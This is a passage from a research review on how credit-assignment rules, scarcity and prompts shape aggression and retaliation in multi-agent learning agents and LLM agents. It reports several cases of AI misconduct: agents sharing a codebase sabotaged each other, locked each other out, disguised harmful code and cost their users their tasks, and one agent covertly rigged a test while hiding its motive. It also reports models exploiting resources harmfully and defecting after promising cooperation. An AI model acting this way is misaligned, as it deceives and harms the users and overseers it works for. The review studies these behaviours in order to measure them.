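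A higher threshold makes the agent more tolerant of errors but lets a partner get away with more small thefts. Harsher punishment deters better but makes each false alarm more damaging.

Accidents are most dangerous when both agents try to judge each other's intentions. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents sometimes took the wrong action by accident. One agent would mistake an accident for hostility and retaliate. The other would then correctly conclude that its partner had become hostile and retaliate in turn, until both settled into conflict. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, the same accidents caused only temporary trouble, because that player had no beliefs about its partner's intentions.

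Forgiveness can end a feud while still deterring attacks. Suppose both workers always return cooperation and forgive each attack with probability q. After one accidental attack, the expected number of retaliatory attacks before one of them forgives is (1 − q)/q, which is nine if q is 0.1 and one if q is 0.5. Each worker cooperates with probability 1 after cooperation and q after an attack, a difference of 1 − q. Attacking is unprofitable as long as this difference stays above Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold of 1/3, so the workers can forgive almost two attacks in three.

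Training may not find this balance, since the selfish learners that Wolfe and Plotkin simulated at first became less forgiving. Forgiveness does better among strategies that compete through selection. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) compared simple strategies in a game where players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. For a wide range of settings, a strategy that retaliates once and then tries to cooperate again came to dominate the population.

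### Seeing the other agent's rewards

Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's advantages during training, Reciprocators observe everyone's rewards, and approximate Markov tit-for-tat has to estimate what its partner gains. Piche and colleagues' agents need information about other agents' payoffs only during training. A developer who trains an agent against copies of itself already has that information, but one who trains against another company's system probably won't.

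*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the partner's reward with the agent's own estimate of what it would get in the partner's place. In the two-worker game, a worker that attacks a peaceful partner gets 4, and would get 0 if their positions were reversed. If both hold back, it gets 3 in either position. Adding the two numbers gives 4 for attacking and 6 for holding back, the same as group reward. Subtracting the second from the first gives 4 and 0, the same as relative reward.

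The method trains a cooperative policy on the sum of the two players' payoffs and a hostile one on the difference between them. The agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps when its partner's behaviour has reduced its own payoff too much, then returns to cooperation. This worked even when the players' payoffs differed in size, as long as the game had the same structure for both. It would presumably work less well if the partner had a quite different goal.

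In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that only cooperated averaged 0.7 against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7. An agent that could switch between cooperating and defecting taught the same kind of learner to cooperate, and together they earned 5.99 out of a possible 6. Retaliation was much less useful in CleanUp-Lite. The table shows how often Morri and colleagues' agents tried to zap their partner during training, and the total reward at the end.

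| Pair | Attempted zaps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | not reported | 14 |
| Two cooperative agents | 11,000 | not compared |
| Cooperative agent and PPO learner | 31,000 | 18 |
| Switching agent and PPO learner | 60,000 | 16 |

The switching agent zapped the most and its PPO partner cleaned the most, but the pair earned no more than the pair with the purely cooperative agent. Zapping a partner for not cleaning also stops it from cleaning. The differences in reward are small compared with the variation between runs. Not all the zaps were deliberate punishment, since an agent with no hostile policy still tried to zap the PPO learner 31,000 times.

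In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study agents that know each other only by reputation. Their agent uses what it sees in public to learn a model of how others respond, then uses the model to trace how an action will affect its reputation and later rewards. Among partners with fixed rules for judging each other, it earned 99% of the reward from full cooperation, while agents trained with standard methods learned to act the same way towards everyone.

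Their setting also raises a problem for agents that retaliate in front of others. If observers judge only the latest action, an agent that refuses to help a known cheat gets the same bad mark as one that never helps anyone. Observers need to consider the recipient's reputation too, or they will mistake justified retaliation for provocation.

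## How much of the observed aggression is due to credit assignment rather than something else?

Each attack in the two-worker game lowers the attacker's own payoff by 1. If it lowered the payoff by more, agents could learn to hold back under the same credit rule. The table shows how much one attack changes the attacker's training reward in a single round.

| Cost of attacking | Own reward | Group reward | Relative reward |
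|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 | +4 |
| 3 | −1 | −4 | +2 |
| 6 | −4 | −7 | −1 |

Agents trained on their own rewards attack when the penalty for attacking is 1, but they would stop if they were trained on group reward or if the penalty rose to 3. The attacks depend on both individual reward and the low penalty, so neither cause accounts for a fixed percentage of them. Researchers can measure how much the attack rate changes when they change only the credit rule in a particular environment. Few experiments do this, and several other causes can produce the same behaviour.

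### Scarcity and cheap weapons

Agents in Gathering learned to fire more when apples were scarcer, although their credit rule never changed. A credit rule can also affect aggression by changing how scarce apples are. On the open Harvest map, Guo and colleagues' agents earned about six times as much under group reward as under own reward. If group-reward agents attacked less there, it might be because they had more apples left, and they might attack just as readily on a bare map. Putting both kinds of trained agent on the same nearly empty map would settle this.

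Scarcity is not the only cause of aggression in language models. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared scarce, moderate and abundant resources in a simulation where agents could share fairly or exploit resources in ways that harmed humans. Some models almost never did harm, while others did so up to 36 times per simulation even when resources were abundant. Models also differed in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where GPT-4o often shared but occasionally attacked.

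A weapon that is powerful or carries little penalty for use can make agents trained under any credit rule look more violent. In the simulated ocean of *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, weaker attacks reduced violence, but populations also grew larger and ate more of the available food. The weaker weapon therefore changed how many agents were competing as well as how well they could fight. The comparison used four random seeds for each weapon strength.

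### Hidden information

An agent that can't see who harmed it may retaliate against the wrong target. Suppose a worker loses reward by accident in 10% of rounds and because its partner attacks in another 5%, and it can't tell the two apart. If it hits back after every loss, two-thirds of its attacks follow accidents. An observer would record those attacks as unprovoked and might blame a credit rule that rewards aggression, even though the worker had learned only to retaliate.

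Credit rules can also differ in the information they require. Reciprocators observe every agent's rewards, so comparing them with agents that observe only their own rewards changes both the credit rule and the available information.

### Chance and multiple equilibria

Two training runs with the same credit rule can end differently because they started from different random networks. Advantage Alignment, for example, produced greedy agents in two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs. If a researcher trains agents three times under each of two rules that have the same effect on aggression, there is a one in ten chance that every run under one rule will show more attacks than every run under the other. With eight runs of each, the chance falls to about one in 6,400.

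Chance matters most when a game has several stable outcomes. In the repeated two-worker game with own reward, constant mutual attack and a peace enforced by grim trigger are both stable if the discount factor is above 1/3. Under group reward, constant mutual attack isn't stable, because either worker would raise the total from 2 to 4 by stopping. Under relative reward, peace isn't stable, because a worker gains 4 by attacking first and gets at least 0 afterwards if it keeps attacking. The credit rule limits which outcomes training can end in, and the random seed may determine which of those the agents reach.

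An average attack rate can hide differences between runs. If half the runs end in peace and half in constant attack, the average attack rate is 50%, although no agent attacks half the time. Researchers need to report how many runs reach each outcome.

### Prompts and habits from human text

Changing a language model's instructions can make it more aggressive without any further training. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) gave some agents a "selfish" prompt that emphasised survival and reproduction but did not tell them to attack each other. In one run with scarce resources, a selfish agent decided that another agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it unprovoked. The victim never hit back and kept trying to arrange joint hunts with a group of moral agents, which ignored it and later killed the attacker.

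Prompts can affect cooperation in less violent games too. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies with either a "selfish" or a "collective" attitude for social dilemmas. The attitude's effect on the strategies varied a lot between models and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

Language models may also have learned to retaliate from human writing, before any multi-agent training. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

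| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |

Wolfe and Plotkin's measure r is the rate at which a model cooperates after its opponent cooperates, minus the rate at which it cooperates after its opponent defects. Opus 4.6 scores 0.88, close to tit-for-tat's 1. Some Google models almost never cooperated after a defection, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation.

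A model may have learned tit-for-tat before any multi-agent training, since the strategy is famous and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that classic games probably appear in models' training data. A researcher who first saw figures like Opus 4.6's after training a model with Advantage Alignment could therefore mistakenly attribute them to the credit rule. Testing the same model before and after multi-agent training would show how much the training added.

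### Three agents and one codebase

Several of these causes came together in the Anthropic experiment that Anderson described, in which agents sharing a codebase sabotaged each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that each episode used three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to translate the same Python program, stored on a fourth machine, but one had to translate it into Rust, one into Go and one into TypeScript. At first, none had any information about the others.

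The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and observed each episode for four hours. *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* (송, 2026) lists the six models as Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how each conflict ended.

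| Ending | What happened | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | About 60% of episodes for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | Some episodes |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution | 98% of episodes for Mythos 5 |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours | Dozens of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

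The 60% figure comes from *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software. The post gives 61% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60% for Opus 4.6, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that most of these models' episodes ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

Counting only how episodes ended would miss attacks that came before a truce. In some Mythos episodes, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and concluded that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

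Some truces also harmed the agents' users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for a test that seemed neutral but that it expected to win, and reminded itself to hide that motive. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users got nothing they had asked for.

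### What explains the differences between models?

Anthropic did not vary a credit rule in this experiment. The agents fought because their instructions were incompatible, they shared a single program, and they had enough access to lock each other out. They also had to work out why their changes kept disappearing. Researchers could test these causes separately by giving all three agents the same target language, restricting their access, or telling them about each other at the start.

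It's also unclear whether the sabotage was aggression or retaliation, because an agent's first interference may have been an accidental result of doing its job. If accidental harm counts as provocation, much of what followed was retaliation. If only deliberate harm counts, the first agent to sabotage another was the aggressor, even though it was responding to what it treated as an attack.

The difference between models is too large to be chance. Mythos 5 ended at most about 2% of its episodes by force, compared with about 60% for the two older models. But the models' training differed in many ways, and Anthropic's results don't show which difference mattered. Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals, but this describes the behaviour more than it explains its origin.

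The six models did not include Opus 4.7, so the experiment also cannot test whether removing the business training that Anthropic linked to misconduct in that model made Opus 4.8 more peaceful.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 also played close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. That may be consistent with their behaviour here, since under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection can set off repeated retaliation. It could also mean that behaviour in a simple game is a poor guide to behaviour in a complicated one.

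The percentages don't estimate how often agents fight in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the researchers deliberately created the conflict, gave the agents full administrative access, and tested only Claude models. Copies of one model can also behave unusually alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch.

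### A test that changes only the credit rule

A better test would train copies of the same agents in the same environment under different credit rules. It could mix rounds of the original two-worker game, where a worker can gain by stealing, with rounds of the altered game, where it can only destroy, at a loss to itself.

The test could then work as follows.

1. Create 20 random starting networks and make a copy of each for every credit rule.
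2. Train the copies with the same sequence of rounds, the same information and the same amount of experience.
3. Stop the training and test all the agents with partners they have never met.
4. Compare each agent with the copies that started from the same network.

Copies of the same network will soon have different experiences because they will learn to act differently. Matching the seeds removes only the initial differences, so the test still needs many runs.

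Relative-reward agents may learn faster simply because a theft changes their training reward four times as much as it changes the training reward of own-reward agents. Rescaling rewards during training can reduce this problem, but it can also change results considerably. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) added a reward-rescaling layer to two of their three learning algorithms. An algorithm that had ranked last of the three in the previous version of their benchmark moved to first, and they think the new layer was probably the main reason.

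Their benchmark, Melting Pot, also provides a model for the third step. Agents may train in the physical environment as much as they like, but they meet a background population of other agents only during testing. The tested agents are sometimes in the majority, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers, and sometimes in the minority, where they have to fit in with the strangers' habits. Without such a test, agents may appear peaceful only because their training partners never attacked them.

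Pairing agents with new partners doesn't fully isolate the effect of credit assignment. If all the agents in a group train under relative reward, each may learn to attack because of how it is credited or because its partners keep attacking it. Training one agent under each credit assignment rule with the same fixed partners, in addition to training whole groups, would separate the two effects.

### What to measure

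The test needs four measures.

- **Unprovoked attacks:** how often an agent attacks a partner that has never harmed it.
- **Attacks after provocation:** how much more often it attacks after its partner does.
- **Length of retaliation:** how many rounds pass, after a single attack by a partner that then stays peaceful, before the agent attacks no more often than it did beforehand.
- **Harm tied to demands:** how much more often it attacks when its partner refuses a demand than when it complies.

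The second and fourth measures are differences so that an agent that always attacks doesn't appear to be retaliating or carrying out threats. The third needs its own test because Singh and colleagues' measure covers only the next round, so it would label tit-for-tat and grim trigger the same way after a single attack.

Researchers should also measure agents' actions rather than their promises. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), language models could apologise and offer compensation after defecting. Some recommended defection in the language of trust and mutual benefit, and models often defected again after saying they intended to rebuild cooperation. The results could not show whether the models were deceptive, had misunderstood the payoffs or had failed to act on their own messages.

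### What each credit rule predicts

The arithmetic and experiments in earlier sections lead to different predictions for each rule. "Own reward" in the table means own reward with a short horizon.

| Credit rule | Unprovoked theft | Unprovoked destruction | Retaliation | Harm tied to demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Common | Rare | Little | Little |
| Group reward | Rare | Rare | Little | Little |
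| Relative reward | Common | Common | Little | Little |
| Opponent shaping | Common against partners that give way | Rare | Common | Possible |
| Advantage Alignment | Rare | Rare | Common, but ends after good treatment | Little |

Destruction most clearly distinguishes relative reward from own reward. Relative-reward agents should show little retaliation because they attack equally often whether or not they are provoked. Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines should produce the same pattern as group reward, but after less training. The exception would be difference rewards calculated at each step with absence as the default, if an attack could leave a partner unable to work in later rounds.

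With a longer horizon, agents trained on their own reward might learn to retaliate and to stay peaceful with partners that do the same. Varying the discount factor separately would show how much of this comes from credit for delayed effects.

If own-reward agents often destroyed without provocation in single rounds, contrary to the predictions, the credit rule would be a poor explanation for their aggression. Researchers would then need to look for failed learning or habits the agents already had.

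### Studies that come close

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* comes close to this design. It compares agents with the same networks, trained in the same environments on either their own reward or the group's, by testing them with unfamiliar partners. Group-reward agents did worse overall, partly because agents that had learned only to cooperate were easy for defectors to exploit. But in Clean Up, only group-reward agents did significantly better than random behaviour.

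The unfamiliar partners usually earned more when they met group-reward agents. This is evidence that the credit rule affects how agents treat strangers, but the higher earnings could come from fewer attacks or from more help. The study also trained each kind of agent only once in each environment. Agapiou and colleagues increased this to three runs, which is still few enough for chance to affect the results.

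Melting Pot could supply the missing measurements, because its environments record events such as one agent zapping another, and researchers could use those records to separate first strikes from replies. In a berry-growing game described by Agapiou and colleagues, a first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If a second zap hits within 50 steps, the target loses 10 points and is removed for 25 steps. Melting Pot's designers also built test partners that switch between behaviours according to simple rules, so they could build one that attacks exactly once.

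Piche and colleagues' comparison of three rules isolates the effect of the credit rule in language models better than most studies do, but it reports average rewards, not attack rates before and after provocation. Morri and colleagues counted attempted zaps, but not how many were retaliation.

Evaluations from 2026 measure some of these quantities in trained models. Willis and colleagues turned each model's strategy into code and ran it against all 5,461 possible opponent histories in a four-player, seven-round game. This can reveal responses that ordinary play would rarely trigger. But the games have no direct attacks, and players see only how many others cooperated, so they can't retaliate against a particular offender.

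*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, but how often varied with the model and the task. The comparison shows that dividing the work between agents can cause problems even when the models stay the same, but it doesn't test the effect of training.

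The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that more simulated dilemmas will reveal much about future agents. Current models are sensitive to wording, may cooperate because they are bad at pursuing a goal, and may behave differently when they recognise a test. The foundation proposes measuring properties such as spite, coerciveness and discounting separately, each with a variety of tasks, and using simulations to check whether those properties predict what happens when agents interact. It also distinguishes an agent's ability to make threats from its tendency to do so. A credit rule could change either, so a model that makes no threats after training may have a weaker tendency to make them or may never have learned how.
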